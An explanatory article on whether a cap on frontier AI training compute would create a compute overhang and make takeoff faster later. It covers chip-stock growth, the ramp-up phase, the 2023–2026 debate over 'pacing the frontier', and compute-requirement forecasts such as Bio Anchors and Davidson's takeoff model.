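# Does restricting frontier training compute now slow AI takeoff later?

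## What a cap on training compute is and why it could speed up AI later

A cap on training compute limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Its supporters see it as a way to slow the development of dangerous AI systems. The most capable models have needed very large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than new ideas for training models. But the cap restricts only how developers use their chips, so factories keep making chips as before.

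Suppose a cap lasts three years and the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every six months, the rate assumed in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI. Capacity would double six times, growing 64-fold, while the largest training run stayed the same size. When the cap ended, a developer with the same share of the world's chips as before could begin a run 64 times as large as the last one. Progress might then resume at its old pace, in which case the cap would have delayed everything by about three years. Or developers might make three years' worth of progress in a few months. Some people fear the second outcome so much that they would rather see AI advance quickly now, while there is less unused capacity to draw on.

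### Compute, chips and algorithms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Ten thousand chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Because training compute grows so fast, people in the field measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The 64-fold increase above is 1.8 OOM.

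The chip stock is all the AI chips in operation, and it limits the size of any single training run. If the largest run uses 2% of the stock, it could in principle grow 50-fold without any new chips. The largest run can therefore grow faster than the stock for some years by using a rising share of it, but not indefinitely.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If researchers find a method that reaches the same test score with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

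A cap fixes training compute, but algorithmic efficiency can still rise. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues known innovations and counts how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If efficiency doubles every year during our three-year cap, models trained at the limit gain a factor of eight in effective compute. When the cap ends, the next run can have 64 × 8 = 512 times the effective compute of the last run before the cap. Only the 64-fold increase in training compute is sudden, because the factor of eight has arrived gradually in models that people have already seen and used.

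### Takeoff, and why its length might matter

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest part of cognitive work to automating all of it, though writers define its start and end differently. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do 100%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the programming work of a leading AI company. It ends at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which surpasses the best human experts in every field. Davidson's measure covers the whole economy, while the AI Futures Project's begins inside a few companies, so three years on one scale and eighteen months on the other could describe the same events.

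Progress between the endpoints can also be uneven. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the second definition and assumes that, for the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. Research compute also grows in the model, and takeoff lasts about 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how little time there may be at the end, when the systems are strongest.

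The end is also when time may be most valuable. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the research project AI Impacts, argues that safety researchers gain more from a month spent near very dangerous models than from a month long before. By then they have powerful models to study and use, and a clearer idea of the danger. Defenders and governments also need time to adapt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) describes cyberdefenders who are still dealing with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when a freely downloadable equivalent appears. He adds that legislation becomes difficult if a bill takes longer to pass than developers take to produce a new generation of models, and that a regulator who relies on quarterly reports may miss a great deal between two of them.

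None of this establishes how valuable a slower takeoff is. AI Impacts leaves open how much better it is to spread two years of progress over two years than to have no progress for two years and then all of it at once. If the difference is small, a cap's effect on when takeoff happens matters much more than its effect on how fast it is.

### Three meanings of "overhang"

Much of the argument turns on the word "overhang", which writers use for at least three things.

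A compute overhang is the gap, 64-fold in the example, between the largest training run developers are doing and the largest they could quickly do if they wished and the rules allowed it. It exists only because the chips exist. AI Impacts rejects the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang, because measures that raised the cost of compute or slowed the spread of ideas would not leave such a reserve. A cap on training runs is the main case where the worry applies.

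A software overhang is the set of undiscovered algorithmic improvements that researchers could find quickly with enough effort. If researchers keep making discoveries under a cap, developers use them at once and little overhang accumulates. But if the benefits of the best ideas are visible only in very large experiments, which the cap forbids, researchers may discover them all together once the cap ends.

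The word can also refer to the many copies of a model that its training hardware can run. A reader's comment beneath the AI Impacts post gives rough numbers for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023: probably about 10,000 chips to train it and about 8 to run it, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies at once. The commenter adds that making a model three times as large takes nine times the compute to train but only three times the compute to run, so the larger model's training hardware could run 3,750 copies. A cap on training does not reduce the number of copies. In the three-year example, the permitted models stay the same size while the number of chips grows 64-fold, so the world can run 64 times as many copies. Those copies might do useful AI research, which is one reason a cap could slow progress less than it slows training runs.

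### Later and slower, later and equally fast, later and faster

A cap that works at all delays the start of takeoff, but its effect on how long takeoff lasts is a separate question. AI Impacts describes two simplified models of a pause. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so everything is delayed by the length of the pause. In the other, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back onto it as soon as the pause ends. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where.

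This example illustrates the difference with invented dates, counted in years from the day the cap takes effect. The cap ends after year 3, and without it takeoff would have run from year 2 to year 5. For simplicity, capabilities stay constant under the cap.

| Case | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Later and slower | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
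| Later and equally fast | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Later and faster | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |

The last row models complete catch-up. At the end of year 3, developers jump to the point they would have reached without the cap, a third of the way through takeoff, and continue from there. Takeoff begins a year late but ends on the original date, so its average speed is 50% higher. This average understates the speed at the beginning, when a year's worth of change happens almost at once.

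According to AI Impacts, this outcome happens only if developers are able to catch up and the restriction either ends suddenly or they find a way around it. A government can prevent the jump by raising the limit in small steps, even if the chips for it are already available. If the restriction never ends and nobody evades it, the size of the overhang makes no difference.

Takeoff can be slower if the cap is lifted gradually, or if training compute grows more slowly afterward. If the delay lasts until developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, training runs can grow only as fast as the chip stock. Takeoff may then take longer, even though it starts with a small burst.

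*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives the faster case in a formal model of one laboratory. Compute keeps growing while the laboratory waits, so it resumes with more than it had when it stopped and passes each later level of capability more quickly than if it had never paused. The "overhang worry", as the paper calls it, is that this adds to the danger. The paper notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement leaves compute unused and then ends, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

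### The dispute from 2023 to December 2026

The argument reached a wide public in February 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the reasoning behind the company's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff to be slow. He thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same year that slower progress now could mean more abrupt change later.

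In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave the opposite advice in an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A common reply was that chips would pile up during the pause. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that Altman, who had made a version of this argument, was also trying to have far more chips made. This weakened his argument, because anyone who wants AGI early on the grounds that spare chips are dangerous has a reason not to add to the supply.

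In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August and found the term vague, but saw some empirical support for the signatories' belief that AI research was close to full automation. It was less clear whether partial automation had already sped up progress. Anthropic's own measurements suggested a new, steeper trend, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

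TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that chief executives also called for a slowdown in September and that China objected to the idea as a "Cold War tactic". On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of on compute. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred this to a limit on compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

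Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legislation to slow the frontier but rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible; he did not cite the compute overhang. Leicht comes closer to the overhang argument when he calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Amodei within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In December ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treated limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative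 form of pacing under discussion.

Amodei also disclosed a small, voluntary restriction on frontier training. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate.

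## How training compute grows: the ramp-up phase and what follows it

### The largest run as a product of four factors

A developer that wants a larger training run can use more chips, run them for longer or waste less of their time. As a formula:

training compute = chip stock × share of the stock × duration × utilisation

The chip stock here means the chips' combined peak speed, in operations per second. The share is the fraction of that stock working on the run, and the duration is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is below one because they often wait for data or for one another. Analysts usually count the stock in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second.

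Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install instead of three. One per cent of those 16 million, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers disclose so little about their newest models that larger runs may well have happened.

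Three of the factors have a ceiling. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and forecasters usually assume 30% or 40%, so better engineering could at most triple it. The share is also capped at 100% in principle, and far lower in practice, because developers need chips for experiments and for their customers. Duration has a practical ceiling. A developer could train one model for three years, but it would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms and then train for a shorter time.

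Suppose a training run must finish by a certain date and starts d years before it. A longer run has more time to accumulate operations, but it uses older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to d × e^(−gd). This is largest when d = 1/g, which is therefore the limit on useful run length. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that hardware performance per dollar rises by 35% a year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and 1/g is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 6 to 14 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

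The chip stock has no comparable ceiling. Factories keep adding chips, and each generation does more operations for the same money. A reader commenting on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post on the future of training compute, splits this factor into the speed chipmakers get from each square millimetre of silicon and the area of silicon they produce. Growth in either could slow, but neither is a fraction capped at one.

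Because of this difference between the factors, training compute grows in two phases. In the ramp-up phase, the largest run grows faster than the chip stock because it takes a rising share of spending and chips. In the ramped-up phase, that share has reached its practical limit and the largest run grows only as fast as the stock. Gloor (2023) introduced the distinction in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. In his account, the ramp-up ends when a training run costs as much as the leading developer is willing to pay. After that, runs grow only as chips get cheaper and, to a lesser extent, as the economy grows.

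The two boundaries may come at different times, so growth can slow in two steps. The largest run could reach its maximum share while the world is still spending more on chips every year, and it would then grow quickly until spending levelled off too. Gloor thinks that considering the ramp-up phase settles much of the dispute over caps, because larger runs today can lead to a slower takeoff only if transformative AI needs more compute than the ramp-up can supply.

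### How fast each factor has grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data to May 2024, gave a similar estimate of four- to fivefold. But data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, and the newer estimate relies largely on older models. OpenAI's total computing power is a rough check, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use. That computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and about fourfold again in 2025.

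The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a regularly updated page of findings, put the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. An older, often repeated figure of 2.3-fold a year covers only Nvidia chips and now looks low for AI chips of all makes. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, begin to count. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable guess for the near future.

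The length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI derived this from 38 models with a known or estimated training time. If that trend continues, runs will reach the limit of about nine months in May 2027. The interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have already reached the limit.

Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the stock grows 2.5-fold and training duration 1.4-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year must come from a rising share of the stock and better utilisation. This figure is only approximate because the estimates cover different periods. The comment beneath *Slowdown After 2028* assumes something similar for the following three years, with the share growing 1.5-fold a year.

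By the same arithmetic, growth in training compute slows as the factors reach their ceilings. When runs stop getting longer, growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. When the share stops rising as well, it falls to 2.5-fold, and training compute doubles every nine months instead of every five. Developers could delay the first slowdown by adding chips faster or spreading a run across several sites, but the share would then reach its ceiling sooner.

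### Where the ramp-up stands in late 2026

The leading developers still use less than half of the world's AI chips, or about half on the lower estimate of the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The total is 6.1 million, or 38% of a stock of 16 million. The individual figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million. The remaining chips are used for other work, such as running smaller developers' models and recommending social media posts.

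Each company's largest training run uses only part of its chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for customers). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

There was already a considerable compute overhang without any cap. If OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for one 8.6-month training run at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, some 30 times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI would have had to close ChatGPT, cancel every experiment and link chips at many sites, so only part of that factor of 30 was available. Still, a developer that wanted a much larger run badly enough could have done one without waiting for new chips.

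Large AI developers have less and less room to increase their share of the world's compute. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of that compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If four or five large developers grew at that pace, their combined share would reach its limit sooner.

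Developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. In May, Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, included a finding that demand for model-generated text was growing much faster than supply. Under these conditions, each chip-hour spent on training costs a developer more in lost sales, which may keep the largest run's share of compute below what the hardware would allow. But sales also pay for more chips, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

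Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need loans, reserves or outside investors to keep expanding. But an August study on the same page, which examined Anthropic's expansion, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

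The largest known data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. The largest site held about 3% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025, and holds between 3% and 4% now if the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026. The biggest sites are therefore growing only slightly faster than the stock, so large increases in the share of the stock used by a single training run will have to come from giving more of a site's time to training or from joining sites together.

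Electricity and components also limit how fast training compute can grow. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* summarises a forecast by Epoch and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that a leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. That is almost as much as all AI in the United States used when the forecast appeared. In the same forecast, American AI capacity grows tenfold to over 50 gigawatts, so the run would use about 8% of it. Memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, so a memory shortage can make the whole chip expensive even when processor capacity is plentiful.

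### Why bigger clusters take longer

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors prefer to pay for a moderate increase, see what the resulting models earn and then decide on the next increase.

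Each of these steps takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to releasing the model, for different amounts of investment:

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
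| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. At the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch estimated for OpenAI's compute stock in dollars, a tenfold increase takes almost three years. Adding a year to that would reduce annual growth to 1.8-fold. By Epoch's extrapolation, OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

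This delay affects a developer's total stock of chips more than its largest training run. Epoch thought laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by moving chips from other work to training. So late in the ramp-up, a slowdown in chip supply may not show in training compute for a while.

The estimate has looked pessimistic in some respects. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Gigawatt-scale sites now take about two years, at the short end of the range in the table. The lead-time analysis projected Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but in Epoch AI's later data it reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

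Even so, Hyperion's 3.7 million would fall short of the trend. If the record kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 million in November 2026, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Hyperion is the largest site in the data for that date. A gigawatt site takes two years to build, so a larger one due by then should already be under construction. It may be missing from the data, which cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If no such site exists, the growth of single sites is about to slow.

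### Forecasts of a slowdown, and reasons to doubt them

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts the sharpest slowdown in the growth of training compute. It estimates that the computing speed of frontier training systems rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for roughly 1.4-fold a year and larger budgets for the rest. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. On the same trend it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post describes as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing at $140 billion, growth in compute falls to 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

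A commenter on the post expects a milder slowdown, to 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep increasing production as well as improving the chips. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years instead of 22. Another reader adds that AI progress lags behind compute because developers need time to learn how to use larger clusters, so a slowdown in compute by 2029 might not become obvious in AI capabilities until 2031 or 2032.

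Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is less pessimistic. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until a single cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. After that, power and chip manufacturing limit the growth of investment to 20% a year. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, and investment levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction. The largest cluster in 2030 then costs $30 billion, compared with $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario.

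Events since then fit the faster scenarios better than the conservative one. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and according to Epoch's data it was due to reach 1.0 million in November. With total AI spending near $1 trillion a year, a $140 billion cluster now seems plausible. A $770 billion cluster still seems unlikely, since it would take most of a year's spending at the current rate.

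The prediction for the years after 2028 is still plausible, because the growth of the chip stock also includes a kind of ramp-up that is not visible in the annual growth figures. According to the comment beneath the post, AI chips made up only 5–10% of the most advanced production in 2025 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. AI chips could therefore multiply without many new factories, by taking over existing capacity. Another reader expects that capacity to run out around 2028. After it does, production can grow only as fast as companies build factories, so the stock's 2.5-fold annual growth may prove as temporary as the rise in the share of it that goes to training.

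The strongest reason to doubt these forecasts is that they all assume an economy that AI has not yet transformed. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers' share stops rising, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Takeoff might cause such a speedup. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could readily add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which would give investors good reason to spend far more. In his model, the rapid growth of training runs to use a larger share of the world's chips is central to takeoffs that last less than a year. A slowdown in 2029 would therefore be most likely if takeoff is still some way off.

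### What a cap does to the overhang and to chip orders

Under a cap on training compute, a permitted run needs a smaller share of the growing chip stock each year, and the compute overhang doubles each time the stock doubles.

If the ramp-up is unfinished when the cap begins, the overhang starts from a higher level. Suppose that on the day the cap takes effect, developers could quickly do a training run five times the size it allows. If the stock of compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, after three years they could do a run almost 80 times the size of the cap. If the ramp-up had been complete at the start, they could do one 16 times the size. Both figures are rough. The 16 is well below the 64 in the earlier three-year example because that example assumed faster growth, at about the rate OpenAI's own capacity grew in 2024 and 2025, which exceeded the world's.

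As the stock of compute grows, more developers also reach the cap. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed limit at that level would restrict a few companies at first and a large part of the industry later.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats a larger overhang as the direct result of a moratorium on large runs, but a cap may also reduce the number of chips companies buy. If investors pay for each expansion only after seeing what the last one earned, a cap could stop them from funding the next, because no company can show that a model ten times as large is profitable without being allowed to train it. Companies also have less use for a giant cluster when the rules allow only small runs.

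How much this could matter follows from the measured rates. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in the year before the cap, 60% of it is less than a year old. Assume that performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, Epoch AI's latest estimate, that no chips wear out and that orders arrive at once. After a three-year cap, the stock would be:

| Yearly spending on chips during the cap | Chip stock after three years |
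|---|---|
| Grows as before | 16 times as large |
| Stays at the level of the year before | 5 times as large |
| Falls to half that level | 3 times as large |
| Stops completely | Unchanged |

If spending stayed level, the overhang would be two-thirds smaller. But even if companies halved their purchases, the stock of computing power would triple, because they would still be adding chips and each dollar would buy more. By reducing spending on chips, a cap on training could therefore shrink the overhang considerably without coming close to preventing it.

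A fall that large in chip orders is far from certain. Inference uses about half of OpenAI's compute, and its customers would still want the permitted models. Much of the world's AI hardware belongs to companies that don't train frontier models. Developers could also keep buying chips for experiments below the cap. If they expected the cap to end soon, they would have another reason to buy, because the developer with the most chips when it ends could do the largest training run.

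The length of the cap probably matters most. Chips on order and data centres under construction would go into service anyway, so a cap of six months would hardly affect the stock. During a cap of several years, companies could cancel or postpone sites that take two years to build and factories that take four or five. The loss would outlast the cap, because a chip factory not started in the second year would still be missing in the sixth. When the cap ended, developers would have a smaller overhang to use up, and for some years the stock would grow more slowly than it had before the cap.

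## How much compute transformative AI needs, and why that decides the answer

Whether takeoff comes during or after the ramp-up phase depends on how much compute it takes to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can measure that amount before someone trains such a system, so forecasters have to estimate it indirectly.

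### Biological anchors

The oldest estimates are based on the computing power of the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain does each second and predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project recounts this history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and thinks the method has a surprisingly good record.

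In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, rather than to run one. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, combines three quantities: the FLOP needed to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, and how fast the largest training run grows as chips get cheaper and budgets rise. The forecast is the year in which the largest training run reaches the requirement.

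Cotra made several guesses of the compute needed to train transformative AI and took a weighted average. Her central guesses start from the brain's computing power and vary the "horizon", which is how long a model must spend processing each training example. Training takes about 5 orders of magnitude more compute if each example requires a month of processing than if a few seconds are enough. Her highest guess is based on all the computation that animal brains have done over the course of evolution. The combined forecast for transformative AI had a median of about 2050.

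### Davidson's two requirements

Bio Anchors estimates when transformative AI will arrive, but measuring the length of takeoff also requires a starting point. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore estimated two compute requirements. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and 10^32 to train AI that can do 20% of them. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), although he thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible. The length of takeoff in years is roughly this gap divided by the yearly growth of effective compute in OOM.

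The evidence for the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about 5 OOM, might take AI from 20% to 100%. Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher. By what Davidson admits is a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would add 120 points, easily enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, or 2 OOM.

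Comparisons with people may mislead, however, because AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. It could automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before it could do the rest, and then the gap would be wide. But the tasks within a job depend on each other so much that a system able to take over some of them without years of reorganisation may be almost good enough to do the whole job.

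Davidson first estimates takeoff speed without any help from AI. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year while the largest run takes a rising share of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 OOM a year afterwards, so crossing 4 OOM takes about eight years. Modeling the delays and bottlenecks in human research more carefully raises this to 12 years. He then assumes AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, and of the work in the wider economy, which shortens takeoff to about five years. When he ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from plausible ranges, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years.

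In the model, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but also makes it end sooner, because AI begins to help with research at a lower level of compute. This does not imply that developers could slow takeoff by hurrying, because the gap depends on how hard different tasks are to automate, which nobody can choose.

### What a lower requirement does to takeoff

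Davidson knew that others expected a much lower requirement than he did, so he repeated the simulations with a median of about 10^31 FLOP:

| Result | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks (median) | 2043 | 2033 |
| Length of takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Length of takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
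| Length of takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

A low compute requirement shortens takeoff for two reasons. First, it limits the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If full automation is only 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) beyond today's models, and those models cannot yet do 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than 3 OOM. Second, takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips. In 2023 Davidson thought developers could raise that fraction by 3 to 4 OOM, and that 1 to 2 OOM would remain by 2030. He assumed the fraction would triple each year once investors recognised what AI was worth. At that rate developers could cross a gap of 2 OOM in two to three years, even without help from AI.

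In Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his personal probability of a takeoff shorter than a year also rises with the lower compute requirement, from about 25% to about 40%. But the effect is weaker if takeoff means the automation of AI research instead of the whole economy. The median takeoff time in the simulations then falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

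Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, preferred a requirement of 3 × 10^29, more than a million times lower than Davidson's. He also thought the gap should be smaller, about 2 orders of magnitude, because the requirement was so low. With those settings and a more optimistic one for the returns to software research, Davidson's model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, followed by runaway progress in mid-2028.

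### The old estimates in late 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later measured 200%. Her main evidence was that researchers had cut the training compute needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could optimise directly for a system that did not exist. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

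John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) feeds newer data into Davidson's model. Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. He also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. To get this figure, he estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had an effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP and could automate roughly 2.5% of AI research tasks, then extrapolated using Davidson's central estimate of 6 orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. Together, the two changes moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2028, although the average over his scenarios is about 2030.

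Crox's 2.5% is a judgement, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He had some support from METR, which found that the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research-engineering problems as people who worked on them for four hours. But a self-contained problem with a clear score is easier to automate than most of what researchers do. Crox's requirement is therefore based more on what AI can already do than Davidson's is, but it still depends on a guess about how much that is.

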